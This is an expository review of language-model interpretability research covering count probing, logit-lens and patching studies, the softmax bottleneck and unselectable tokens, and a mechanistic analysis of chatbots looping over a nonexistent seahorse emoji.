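In Venkatesh's prompts, each additional apple adds one token. There was only one prompt for each list length, so a probe that detected the position of the last token would score as well as one that detected the count. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found that language models distinguish absolute positions even with rotary position embeddings, which most current models use and which are designed to encode only the distance between tokens.

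Some of Venkatesh's own results fit this explanation. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe's R² is below zero for the embeddings, which contain no position information, and nearly perfect one layer later. In the final layer, R² is lower in the two models that count correctly (0.86 and 0.84) than in Llama 3.2 3B, which doesn't (0.93). If the probe were measuring a count that the models use to answer, R² should be higher in the models that count correctly.

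Adding unrelated text of varying length before the list would separate position from count, but Venkatesh did not test this. The paper compares lists of repeated words with lists of different words in Llama 3.2 1B. In the middle and later layers, the probe's average error was 0.09 to 0.25 for repeated words and 0.29 to 0.52 for different words, even though the model answered correctly only for the different words. Venkatesh takes this as evidence that the model represents the count well even when it answers incorrectly. However, both kinds of list get longer as the count rises, and length is easier to detect in the repeated-word prompts because they differ in nothing else.

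Letter counting has a similar problem with word length, as Sato and Sasano found. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), choosing words so that each count was equally common made word length a predictor of the count. The number of repeated letters in a word alone predicted the answer 59% of the time. Datta and colleagues also balanced their words by count and do not mention matching them for length, so word length may have helped their probes too.

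Researchers often check a probe with a control task, in which they assign random labels to words and see whether the probe can learn them. If it can, its success on the real task may come from memorization. Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks. They argue that the probe could not have memorized the counts, because the test words never appeared in the training set, and that a single linear layer has little capacity for memorization anyway. This is a good answer to the worry about memorization, but the probe could still have relied on word length or on related words in the training set. Related words accounted for about half the success of Itzhak and Levy's spelling probe.

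### Longer lists and larger models

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) give the most careful evidence that a model can represent the correct count and still answer wrongly. They asked seven chat models with 14 to 72 billion parameters how many items a bracketed list contained. All models received the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items, made up of common words, rare words, foreign words or random strings.

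The models made different kinds of mistakes. Qwen2.5 32B was right on every list of 10 common words but on only 5% of lists of 11, which it usually counted as 12. It scored 85% on lists of 14 and 0% on lists of 15. Gemma 2 27B also tended to answer with even numbers. Llama 3.1 70B usually undercounted, and the wrong answers of OLMo 2 32B clustered around a few mid-range numbers. Splitting the items into more tokens did not make the task harder, since all seven models did better on random strings than on common words, although the strings had about four times as many tokens per item.

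Ait Hou and colleagues then trained probes on the last layer's vector at the position where the answer begins, using 520 lists of common words. When a model's answer was wrong, the probe still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. They compared this with three baselines:

- A probe trained on shuffled counts was right about 7% of the time.
- Always guessing the most common true count among the wrong answers was right 11% to 26% of the time.
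- A probe trained to predict the model's own answer was right on 40% to 76% of the errors.

The third baseline shows that the probe was not just reading the answer the model was about to give. The contrast is clearest for the Qwen models and weaker for OLMo and Llama, so the researchers apply the description "knows but won't say" only to some model families. The common words in their published examples are single tokens in Qwen's tokenizer, so the prompt still gets longer as the count rises.

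The vectors seem to distinguish counts within a range without arranging them along a line that continues beyond it. In Qwen2.5 32B, a probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for every longer list and was never right. But a probe trained on all lengths except one identified the missing length over 70% of the time for most of the longer lists.

Logit lens results suggest that the error arises late in the models that prefer even numbers. The researchers supplied the first digit of a two-digit answer and tracked the models' predictions for the second digit through the layers. In Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B, the correct digit ranked above the wrong one in the middle layers but fell below it later. For a list of 11 items, Qwen2.5 32B gave a final probability of 88.5% to "12" and 11.1% to "11".

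They next tried to reverse the error by multiplying the output of one late MLP by −0.5. To avoid picking a layer that worked by luck, they chose it on half of the errors and tested it on the other half. This corrected 20% of the errors in Qwen2.5 32B and 25% in Qwen2.5 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B. In earlier trials on eight errors, the success rates were about 70%. Across all lists, the change to Qwen2.5 32B corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. The difference between models suggests that the same mistake may have different mechanisms, so a fix found in one model may not work in another.

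Making the models list the items before giving a total nearly eliminated the problem. Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B then scored 98% to 100%, and OLMo 2 32B scored at least 97%. As with spelling out a word, listing the items lets a model read the count from its own text.

### Overwritten, outvoted or misaligned

Even if the true count is present in the last vector of a model that answers wrongly, overwriting is not the only explanation. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a simple counterexample. Suppose the correct answer Z is 0 or 1, each half of the time, and the final vector contains Z exactly. The model's two logits are

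s_0 = 0 and s_1 = Z − 2

The second logit is −2 or −1, which is always below 0, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the final vector gives the correct answer every time the model is wrong. No information about Z is lost between that vector and the logits, because the second logit fully determines Z. The errors come from a constant preference for 0 that outweighs the evidence for the correct answer.

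Qwen's tendency to answer "1" could work in the same way. The logits of "2" and "3" might rise with the true count but never exceed the logit of "1". To test this, researchers can train one decoder on the final vector and another on the logits of the candidate answers. If the first does reliably better, information was lost between the vector and those logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this test on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, using prompts that assign tasks to names and then ask for one of the assignments. On the model's errors, they detected no advantage for the decoder trained on the final vector. Both decoders were right less than a fifth of the time, so the test could have missed a real difference.

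In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) proposes that the model represents the count along a direction that the output step does not use. The prompts were questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. In Qwen3-8B, probes recovered the count almost perfectly, but the count's direction was nearly perpendicular to the digit rows of the unembedding matrix. The cosine between them, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at most 0.032 in absolute value, no larger than for random directions.

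Garcia then retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9. When the model had to choose among those digits, its accuracy rose from 13.7% to 60.7%, but it was never right when it could write freely. After a small change to the attention weights, 83.1% of its freely written answers were correct. This suggests that part of the problem lies before the output step. The probes averaged the vectors at the places where the passage names the animals, whereas the output step reads only the last position. The count may not have reached that position in a usable form.

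If a late MLP overwrites the count, the logit lens should rank the correct number first at some earlier layer, as it did for Ait Hou and colleagues. If the count is misaligned, the correct number should never rank near the top. In Garcia's tests on Qwen3-8B, its median rank at the last layer was around 55,000 out of 152,000 tokens. The two studies used different models and prompts, so both explanations may be correct for their own cases.

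Similar gaps exist in models that process images and video. *RepProbe* (2026) tests whether a video model can count repeated actions, and finds that a probe recovers the count far more accurately than the model's answers do. It notes that a linear probe is no more powerful than the output step, since both compute weighted sums of the same vector. The output step could therefore have read the count, but its weights have to work for every text the model might write, while the probe's weights are fitted only to this task.

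### When a model demonstrably uses a count

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a property that a probe can decode but the model hardly uses. Small models trained on balanced brackets represented how deeply each bracket was nested, and a probe could recover this depth even for new kinds of sequences. Removing the directions the probe relied on had almost no effect on the models' behavior.

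*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the vectors for the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes recovered the count from the object vectors, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

Language models clearly use a count of the characters in the current line of text. Much of their training text, such as emails and source code, breaks its lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model has to know how many characters the line already contains, how wide the lines are, and how long the next word is, none of which is visible in the token numbers.

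In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Their main example has lines about 50 characters wide, and the current line has 42 so far. The next word should be "aluminum", which doesn't fit, so the model predicts a line break.

The model first estimates the number of characters in the line. Several attention heads in the first two layers together count about four characters for each token since the last line break and adjust for unusually long or short tokens. The count lies on a curve within six dimensions of the residual stream. Nearby counts have similar vectors, and the curve winds through these dimensions, which keeps 150 different counts distinguishable without making any vector very long.

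Other attention heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines. Each head transforms the two counts so that they match most closely when a certain number of characters remains. This number differs between heads, so together they indicate how much room is left. Near the end of the network, the model represents the remaining room and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

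Gurnee and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the vectors. When they removed the six dimensions that hold the count, the model became much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly worse at predicting other tokens. They also replaced one count with another at the end of the aluminum example:

h_new = h − μ_42 + μ_c

Here μ_42 is the average vector for a count of 42 characters, and μ_c is the average for another count c. Making this substitution within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Prompt length cannot explain the result, because the character count restarts on every line.

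The researchers could also predict how to mislead the model. Some of the attention heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker used in code diffs. Inserting "@@" into the text drew these heads away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction, although the line had not become longer. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

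The model's count of characters in the line is approximate, and probes for it were typically off by about five characters. The model stores the count along a curve, but a simple linear probe had an R² of 0.985 after the first layer, which might suggest a straight line. The researchers started with probes and patching but made little progress toward finding the mechanism, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. They found the right ones only after breaking the vectors down into features, which are recurring directions that an algorithm extracts without being told what to look for.

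For list counting, the closest equivalent is an experiment in which Ait Hou and colleagues added the difference between the average vectors for the correct count and for the model's wrong answer. With the best settings, this corrected 28% to 43% of the errors in the three models they tested. But they had to add the difference at two to eight times its natural size, and doing so also made correct answers wrong. In Gemma 2 27B, accuracy on a set of lists the model had counted correctly fell from 100% to 35%. Adding the difference can therefore change the answer, but it is uncertain whether the models normally rely on these directions.

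*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) provides stronger evidence that models keep a running count and update it as a sequence continues. The experiment copied the vectors at the last eight to twelve items from one sequence into another without changing the text. If the models used the copied count, they would continue from it instead of from the count in their own text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did so exactly in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Copying vectors from a sequence with the same count changed nothing.

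## What the output layer can and cannot select

The output layer only compares the final vector with one fixed vector per token. Because this comparison is simple, researchers can prove which tokens and probabilities it can produce, however good the earlier layers are.

### Choosing a token by dot product

Let h be the rescaled final vector and w_i the row of token i in the unembedding matrix. Their dot product, the token's logit, depends on two lengths and an angle:

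z_i = w_i · h = |w_i| |h| cos θ_i

Here |w_i| and |h| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ_i is the angle between them. Greedy decoding picks the token with the largest logit. The length of h multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it changes how far apart the probabilities are but not which token is picked. The length of w_i does affect whether token i is picked.

Saying that a model picks "the nearest token" is therefore imprecise. Suppose h and the vector for "cat" are both (1, 0), and the vector for "dog" is (3, 3). The "dog" vector points 45 degrees away from h, but its greater length gives it a logit of 3, compared with 1 for "cat". The nearest token is guaranteed to have the highest logit only if all token vectors have the same length.

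In the small models that Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) studied in *Stolen Probability*, the output vectors varied widely in length and their angles fell in a narrow range, so length largely determined the logits. Based on the open Pythia models, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) suggests that these vectors have more similar lengths in large language models. If so, saying that the output layer selects the "nearest" vector is a better approximation for large models.

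### The softmax bottleneck

The output step cannot set each token's probability independently. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) illustrates this with the vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", which tend to form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram is exact, w_king + w_woman = w_queen + w_man. Taking the dot product with h gives the same equation for the logits, and softmax turns it into

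p_king × p_woman = p_queen × p_man

Suppose the token vectors satisfy king + woman = queen + man. For any hidden state h, the logits of "king" and "woman" then have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man", so the two pairs of probabilities have the same product. Now suppose the next word in some story should be "king" or "woman" with a probability of 45% each, and "queen" or "man" with 5% each. The products would be 0.2025 and 0.0025, so no h can produce this distribution. The model can't even rank "king" and "woman" above both other words, because their logits would then have the larger sum. Real token vectors form such parallelograms only approximately, which loosens the constraint.

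The general limit follows from taking the logarithm of softmax, as Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018) do in *Sigsoftmax*:

log p = W_U h − c·1, where c = log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The "1" in the formula is a vector of ones, so the formula subtracts the same number c from every logit. If h has d entries, W_U h is a weighted sum of the d columns of W_U. Every vector of log-probabilities the model can produce is therefore a weighted sum of the same d + 1 vectors: the d columns and the vector of ones.

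A model's log-probabilities form a table with one row per context and one column per token. The table's rank, the maximum number of linearly independent rows, is at most d + 1, where d is the dimension of the model's final hidden state. If the language's true log-probabilities form a table of higher rank, the model must give wrong probabilities for at least one context, however powerful its other layers are. Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck.

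In current models, d is far smaller than the vocabulary. *Detecting and Preventing Unargmaxable Outputs in Bottlenecked Neural Networks* (Grivas, 2024) lists 4,096 dimensions for 32,000 tokens in Llama 2, and 8,192 for 256,000 in Command-R. OpenAI did not publish d for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but outside researchers used the rank limit to infer a value of 4,096 from the model's outputs, for a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

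The bottleneck matters only if language needs a higher rank than the model allows. Yang and colleagues thought it did, because small changes in context can shift the probabilities in many different ways. "North" is often followed by "Korea" in news about international politics, but rarely in a textbook on US history. Their remedy, a mixture of softmaxes, computes several final vectors for each context and averages the resulting distributions:

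p = Σ_k π_k softmax(W_U h_k)

The mixture averages several distributions using weights π_k that sum to one. One distribution can favor "king" and another "woman", so the average can favor both. Averaging the vectors before the softmax would not help, because it would produce a single vector h again. On a standard test, the mixture lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reported a smaller drop, from 21.75 to 21.32, with its best mixture.

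More direct evidence now suggests that the rank limit causes little prediction error. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) took about 84,000 contexts from Pythia's training text and counted which tokens followed each one. Izzo then fitted logits of rank 2,560, the hidden size of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, directly to these distributions, without requiring a network to compute them. These logits fit the distributions far better than those of any trained Pythia model, including the largest, with 12 billion parameters. For models at least this wide, most of the error on these contexts must therefore have another cause. It remains open whether the same would hold for many more contexts, since Pythia made about 300 billion predictions during training.

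In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens at once.

Neither result contradicts Yang and colleagues' theorem, which requires an exact match for every token, however improbable. Izzo measured the total difference in probability, which errors on very unlikely tokens barely affect. The bottleneck is real, but it probably distorts the probabilities of the many unlikely tokens more than those of the few likely ones.

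### Tokens that can never score highest

Some arrangements of token vectors have a more drastic effect, because they make it impossible for a token to win. Take a vocabulary of four tokens with two-dimensional vectors:

A = (2, 0), B = (−1, 2), C = (−1, −2), D = (0.5, 0)

A, B and C are the corners of a triangle, and D lies inside it. The triangle is the convex hull of the four vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. Any point inside it is a weighted average of the corners, and for D the weights are

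D = ½A + ¼B + ¼C

Taking the dot product with any h gives

h·D = ½(h·A) + ¼(h·B) + ¼(h·C)

D's logit is therefore always a weighted average of the other three. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, and it equals that value only if all three are the same, which here happens only when h is zero. For every other h, at least one of A, B and C has a higher logit than D. Even when h points straight at D, as (1, 0) does, D's logit is 0.5 and A's is 2. Demeter and colleagues showed that the same proof works in any number of dimensions.

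Greedy decoding will never pick D, but random sampling can. D has a probability of about 17% at h = (1, 0), and no h raises it above about 26%. Greedy decoding misses D because D lies inside the triangle, not just because its vector is short. If D moved to (−1.5, 0), it would still be the shortest of the four, but it would lie outside the triangle, and greedy decoding would pick it whenever h pointed directly at it.

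The proof assumes no bias terms, which are fixed numbers added to each token's logit. A bias of 1 for D would give it the highest logit whenever h is close to zero. Many translation models have bias terms, but the output step described here does not.

Even with few dimensions, no token has to lie inside the hull. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough for a vocabulary of any size. If all token vectors lie on a circle around the origin, each token is the most probable when h points at its vector. Lengthening h then raises that token's probability from an equal share to as near 100% as desired. The output layer can therefore select any token with the right probability, provided training arranges the vectors well.

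Early models often gave little probability to interior words, whose output embeddings lie inside the convex hull of the other words' embeddings. Demeter and colleagues trained small models with 50 to 200 dimensions, and an approximate test classified between 2,000 and 6,200 words in each as interior. They then compared the 500 interior words and the 500 other words with the highest peak probabilities in the training text. In one model with 50 dimensions, these peaks averaged 0.004% for interior words and 44% for the others. The effect weakened in larger models. In a mixture-of-softmaxes model, the average peak for interior words rose from 0.4% with 50 dimensions to 40% with 200.

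In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) developed an exact test and applied it to 150 public models. For each token, they first set h equal to the token's own vector. If another token won, they reflected h across the boundary where the two tokens tie and tried again. If this failed too many times, they used linear programming, which either finds an h that makes the token win or proves that none exists.

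Tests of seven language models, including BERT and GPT-2, found no tokens that the output layer could not select. Of 143 translation models, 13 had such tokens, and all 13 came from one group of 32 models with 512 dimensions and bias terms. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled text, and only two were recognizable word stems. One of these stems, "erecti" in a Bulgarian-to-English model, occurred mainly in misspellings and rare medical words.

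The numbers are probably low because some other token must outscore an interior token in every direction, and a larger space has many more directions. For 10,000 random vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect no interior tokens above about 30 dimensions. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* supports their result, finding none in two further language models, one with a vocabulary of about 260,000. An online post, *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens*, reports some interior tokens in GPT-2, but it carries a notice that corrections are pending.

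Even if a model's weights are secret, outsiders could check whether one token's vector is a weighted average of others. If it is, the token's logit is the same weighted average of the other tokens' logits for every prompt, so the relationship is visible in the outputs. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* describes how to use this relationship.

These tests prove that a suitable h exists, but not that the network ever produces it. Grivas and colleagues point out that a token can pass the test and still be very hard to produce, because the earlier layers never learned to move h into the region where that token has the highest score.

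### A limit on training

Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer does more harm during training than when the model writes. In training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates how each weight should change to make the correct token more probable. For the logits, this calculation gives p − y, where y is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The result has one entry per token, but the layers before the output receive only

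W_Uᵀ(p − y)

which has d entries. The multiplication removes any part of p − y that is perpendicular to all the columns of W_U. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, Godey and Artzi found that the removed part had 95% to 99% of the length of the whole.

The surviving part has 14% to 31% of the original length, not 1% to 5%, because the two parts are perpendicular and their squared lengths add up. Choosing 1,600 directions at random out of 50,257, the sizes in the largest GPT-2, would preserve about 18% of the length, so the output matrix seems to do little better than chance at preserving the signal. A matrix chosen for this purpose could do much better, because fewer than 1,000 directions capture 70% of the signal in one of the Pythia models.

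The earlier layers could not have acted on the missing part directly, because it requires changes to the logits that no change in h can produce. Without those changes, each step improves the predictions less. Godey and Artzi changed the logits by the same total amount in two ways, either freely or only through h. The free change reduced the prediction error orders of magnitude more efficiently.

To measure the effect on training, they built eight models with about 2 billion parameters each and identical layers up to the output. They restricted the rank of the output matrix to values from 32 to 4,096 and trained each model on 11 billion tokens. The model with rank 4,096 matched the final error of the one with rank 32 after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth as many. Most of the benefit came from the lower end of this range, though. The average benchmark score was 42.0 at rank 32, 50.4 at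 rank 1,024 and 50.8 at rank 4,096. A lower rank also limits which distributions the model can express, so this experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Godey and Artzi ran a second experiment to test whether a model can learn a language that it is able to express. They invented a language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol, such as "A A A A". Their proof about two dimensions implies that a model can express this language perfectly for any vocabulary size. They trained a model with 576 dimensions on versions with 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and at the largest sizes no learning rate they tried worked properly. The model repeated a symbol a few times and then drifted to others.

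The amount of training text stayed the same, however. Based on Godey and Artzi's settings, each symbol appeared in about 625 sequences with the smallest vocabulary but only about five with the largest, so some of the difficulty may come from having fewer examples per symbol. The compression is well established, but it is less certain how much it slows the training of a normal model. If the effect is large, the output layer limits what a model learns to represent. A mixture of softmaxes would not fix this, because its training signal still passes through a vector with d entries. Godey and Artzi tried three other remedies, and all of them slowed learning.

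### When no token fits

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 3, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of −97, −98 and −100. Even if every token matches the final vector badly, the best of them can get a high probability. The raw logits are not a reliable measure of fit either, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and does not constrain the overall level of the logits.

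A token's probability estimates how often it would come next in text like the training data. Izzo found that for 20% of the sampled contexts, the model's distribution differed from the actual frequencies by at most 0.56 percentage points in total. A high probability can therefore mean that a token is the usual continuation, even if it describes the model's internal content poorly. For example, only certain bytes can follow the first bytes of an emoji, and the model may give one of them nearly all the probability even if no emoji fits what the model represents.

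A flat next-token distribution is ambiguous. After "My name is", no token is very probable because thousands of names would fit, but the distribution might look equally flat if the model had no good continuation. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at what the model writes next or at its internal vectors.

A model can express that nothing fits if an earlier layer represents this and raises the logit of a suitable token, such as the "There" in "There is no such emoji". Similarly, a model can usually express something that has no token of its own by spelling a rare word in pieces or describing a thing that has no name. Even ordinary text can be split into tokens in many ways. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) calculates that Llama 2's vocabulary allows more than 10^267 token sequences for the paper's own abstract.

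Models rarely use other splits, though. The same study found that the standard split usually has almost all of a string's probability. If a model can't select one of the tokens in that split, it can produce the string only through another split, which training has made very unlikely. It can often use a different word instead, but as Grivas notes, this is harder for names and identifiers, which have to be exact.

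A model that writes several tokens also has to choose them one at a time. Suppose a user asks for an emoji that doesn't exist, and the model gives a 30% probability to a token that begins many emoji, 25% to "No", 25% to "There" and 20% to "Unfortunately". Each of the last three would begin a correct answer. Greedy decoding picks the emoji token, although the other three have a combined probability of 70%. The model then has to continue from the start of an emoji.

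## The seahorse emoji loop

In September 2025, chatbots began to fail in this way when users asked them for a seahorse emoji. No such emoji exists in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character, including emojis. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, generated a reply stating that there was one, followed by an emoji of a different animal. The reply continued with a correction, a promise of the real seahorse and another wrong emoji. In one conversation that a user posted, the model printed a unicorn, a dragon, merpeople, a shrimp and a horse, then a jellyfish as its final answer, followed by a retraction of that answer too.

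A post on X on September 6 drew attention to the problem, according to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a website that appeared within days to compare models' answers. Futurism quoted similar loops from ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but Google's AI Mode, which draws on search results, answered correctly. Some loops were very long. The output of one, recorded by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in late 2025, included a claim to have consulted Poseidon, a joke about an "infinite loop error", and the beaver emoji's code, U+1F9AB, given as the seahorse's.

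### The emoji people remember

According to Emojipedia's *The Seahorse Emoji WAS Real (But Not the One You Remember)* (2026), Unicode has never included a seahorse emoji, and neither did the early Japanese phone sets, such as SoftBank's from 1997 and NTT DoCoMo's from 1999. Unicode declined a proposal for one in 2018, and it doesn't allow declined emoji to be proposed again for four years. A second proposal has been possible since 2022, but Emojipedia reports that nobody has seriously tried.

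Many people nevertheless remember an emoji of a small seahorse with a curled tail, usually facing left. Emojipedia calls this a Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share. In 2026 the researcher Matt Sephton found an old seahorse emoji in the manual for a 1988 Toshiba word processor, where it takes the dragon's place among the zodiac animals. Very few people who remember a seahorse emoji can have used that machine, so it probably isn't the source of the memory.

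The best-known analysis of the loop is *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) by Theia Vogel, an independent AI researcher. In a passage quoted by *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Vogel suggests two reasons why models, like people, mistakenly treat the emoji as real. They may have learned the mistake from people who wrote about the emoji, or they may have inferred it from the many other sea animals in Unicode. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training a model on text that never mentions a seahorse emoji and checking whether it still answers that one exists.

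### What the logit lens showed

Vogel first asked Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5, GPT-5's chat version and Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether there is a seahorse emoji, 100 times each, and told them to answer with one word. All four answered yes every time.

To find out where the wrong emoji comes from, Vogel applied the logit lens to Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt contained the question "Is there a seahorse emoji?" and the beginning of a reply, "Yes, there is a seahorse emoji:", so the model had to write the emoji next. Vogel looked at every fourth layer of the model's 80, at the three positions where it predicts the emoji's tokens.

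In the early layers, the lens showed unrelated tokens. At layer 52, the top tokens for the three positions were "sea", "horse" and "horse". At layer 72, the top tokens for the first position included pieces of the word "seahorse" and a token for the two bytes F0 9F, which begin most emoji. The model then output a fish emoji.

Vogel interprets the late vector as a combination of two concepts, "seahorse + emoji". As a control, she replaced "seahorse" with "fish" in both the question and the reply. Layer 72 then showed "fish" with the same emoji token, and the model printed the fish emoji. On this reading, the model prepares an emoji that doesn't exist the same way as a real one, and fails only when it has to produce the bytes.

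### How a seahorse becomes a fish

According to an explanation quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, the model builds a final vector that combines "seahorse" and "emoji", but no row of the unembedding matrix matches the combination, so a related token gets the highest score.

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose vectors have only three entries, which stand for "sea animal", "horse" and "emoji", and each emoji has its own token. The final vector is h = (3, 2, 3), and the vocabulary contains four tokens.

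| Token | Vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 | 56.0% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 | 20.6% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 | 20.6% |
| Car emoji | (0, 0, 1) | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | 2.8% |

If a seahorse emoji existed and had the vector (1, 1, 1), its logit would be 8 and its probability about 81%. Without it, the same h makes the fish the most probable token. If h were slightly different, such as (2, 3, 3), the horse would be the most probable instead. Such differences may explain why models print different animals.

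Llama 3.3 writes the tropical fish emoji in three tokens. The emoji's bytes are F0 9F 90 A0, and those of the horse face are F0 9F 90 B4. The two differ only in the last byte, so the first token doesn't determine which animal will appear. The byte A0 also occurs in many unrelated characters, so its row in the unembedding matrix can't represent only the tropical fish.

So the output step can't choose among whole emoji the way it does in the example. At the last position, the earlier layers have to turn whatever animal they represent into a vector that favors one particular byte. In training, they learned which byte completes the fish emoji, but there is no seahorse emoji, so they had no byte to learn for it. Part of the substitution probably happens in those layers, before the final dot products.

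### How much the lens proves

Vogel's account is plausible, but the lens results don't establish it. The words "seahorse" and "emoji" each appear twice in the prompt, so it isn't surprising to find them in the vectors. A model that was about to write "there is no seahorse emoji" would probably represent both words too. A useful control would be another nonexistent emoji for which the model gives the correct answer. If the lens showed the same combination there, the combination wouldn't be evidence that the model is preparing to print the emoji.

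The lens also doesn't show that the vector is a sum of two concepts. It lists the highest-scoring tokens, which could be competing continuations. Vogel warns that the lens doesn't reveal the model's full internal state, and the original post on the method, *interpreting GPT*, has a similar caveat. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* offers a version with a trained correction for each layer, which could be used to check the result.

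A Bau Lab course gives students rival explanations for a lens result, such as a tokenization artifact, and asks them to design an experiment to distinguish each from the main hypothesis. According to Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji*, a commenter named van der Meulen proposed one such explanation on September 7, 2025: the model splits "seahorse" into "sea" and "horse", and the first part leads it to sea-life emoji, often the tropical fish. The "sea" and "horse" at layer 52 seem to support this, but the lens can only display tokens, so a single seahorse concept might also appear in pieces.

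Vogel's experiment changed the prompt but not the vectors, so activation patching could provide stronger evidence. If researchers copied the late vectors from the fish prompt into the seahorse prompt and the model then printed a plain fish, that would show that these vectors determine the animal. Researchers could also remove only the "horse" part of the vectors and check whether the model becomes less likely to print a horse.

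The analysis also covers only the first emoji in one model's answer, so it doesn't explain the repeated corrections. It can't show why models say yes either, because the prompt already contained "Yes, there is a seahorse emoji". The most famous loops came from GPT-5 and Claude, whose weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't repeat the analysis on them.

### A false belief

The loop combines a false belief that a seahorse emoji exists, the lack of any string that could produce one, and corrections that leave the belief in place. In *The Model Has No Seahorse*, Spicker (2026) disputes that the model holds a false belief. He argues that its "world-knowledge is correct" and that only the output channel fails, so more factual training would not help.

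But a model that answers "yes" when asked whether Unicode contains a seahorse is making a factual error. Vogel's one-word test shows this error without requiring the model to print any emoji. In a later poll by Opper, a company that puts the same question to several models, GPT-5 said that the seahorse emoji was U+1F99F and was introduced in 2018, which is the correct code and date for the mosquito emoji.

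A consistent "yes" is still imperfect evidence that a model believes a seahorse emoji exists. People mostly ask about emoji that exist, so a model might have learned to say yes to any question about whether an emoji exists. Asking about many nonexistent emoji, including some that nobody falsely remembers, would test this, but Vogel's numbers cover only the seahorse.

### An emoji with no string

Language models can't print a seahorse emoji because Unicode doesn't have one. Spicker attributes the failure to the vocabulary, which has no token for a seahorse emoji, but Llama 3.3 has no single token for the tropical fish emoji either and prints it without difficulty. Llama's vocabulary includes all 256 bytes, so it could encode a seahorse emoji without new tokens if the Unicode Consortium accepted one, although the model would have to learn which bytes to write.

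This affects the remedy Spicker proposes, which is to give models information about their own vocabulary that they could consult before answering. A search for single tokens would wrongly suggest that the tropical fish emoji is missing, and a search for possible byte sequences would find codes that Unicode has not assigned to anything. A current list of Unicode emoji would show whether an emoji exists.

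The model can still tell the truth, because "There is no seahorse emoji" consists of ordinary words. It faces a task that no sequence of tokens can complete only after it has said that the emoji exists. Spicker compares the model to a translator who replaces an untranslatable French word with the nearest English one without saying so. The comparison fits the model's use of a fish emoji as a substitute, but the translator starts from a real word, and Unicode has no seahorse emoji.

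### A correction that doesn't correct the belief

Once the model has printed a fish emoji, the emoji's tokens become part of its input, and the model can recognize it as a fish, which it could not do while it was still predicting the bytes. This is evidence that the last attempt failed, but not that every attempt will. The model's weights have not changed, and the text still contains the claim that a seahorse emoji exists, so a likely continuation is another statement that the real emoji is coming. That returns the model to almost the same point, with one more animal ruled out.

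In Van der Meulen's similar account of the corrections, writers often correct their own statements, so a correction becomes the most probable continuation once the wrong animal appears. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that visible text alone can trigger a correction. When researchers altered a model's vectors to push it off topic, the model sometimes interrupted itself and started again. Inserting off-topic text into the answer also produced restarts. Across 146 self-corrections, features linked to the behavior were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in answers without a correction, but this doesn't show that the features cause the restarts.

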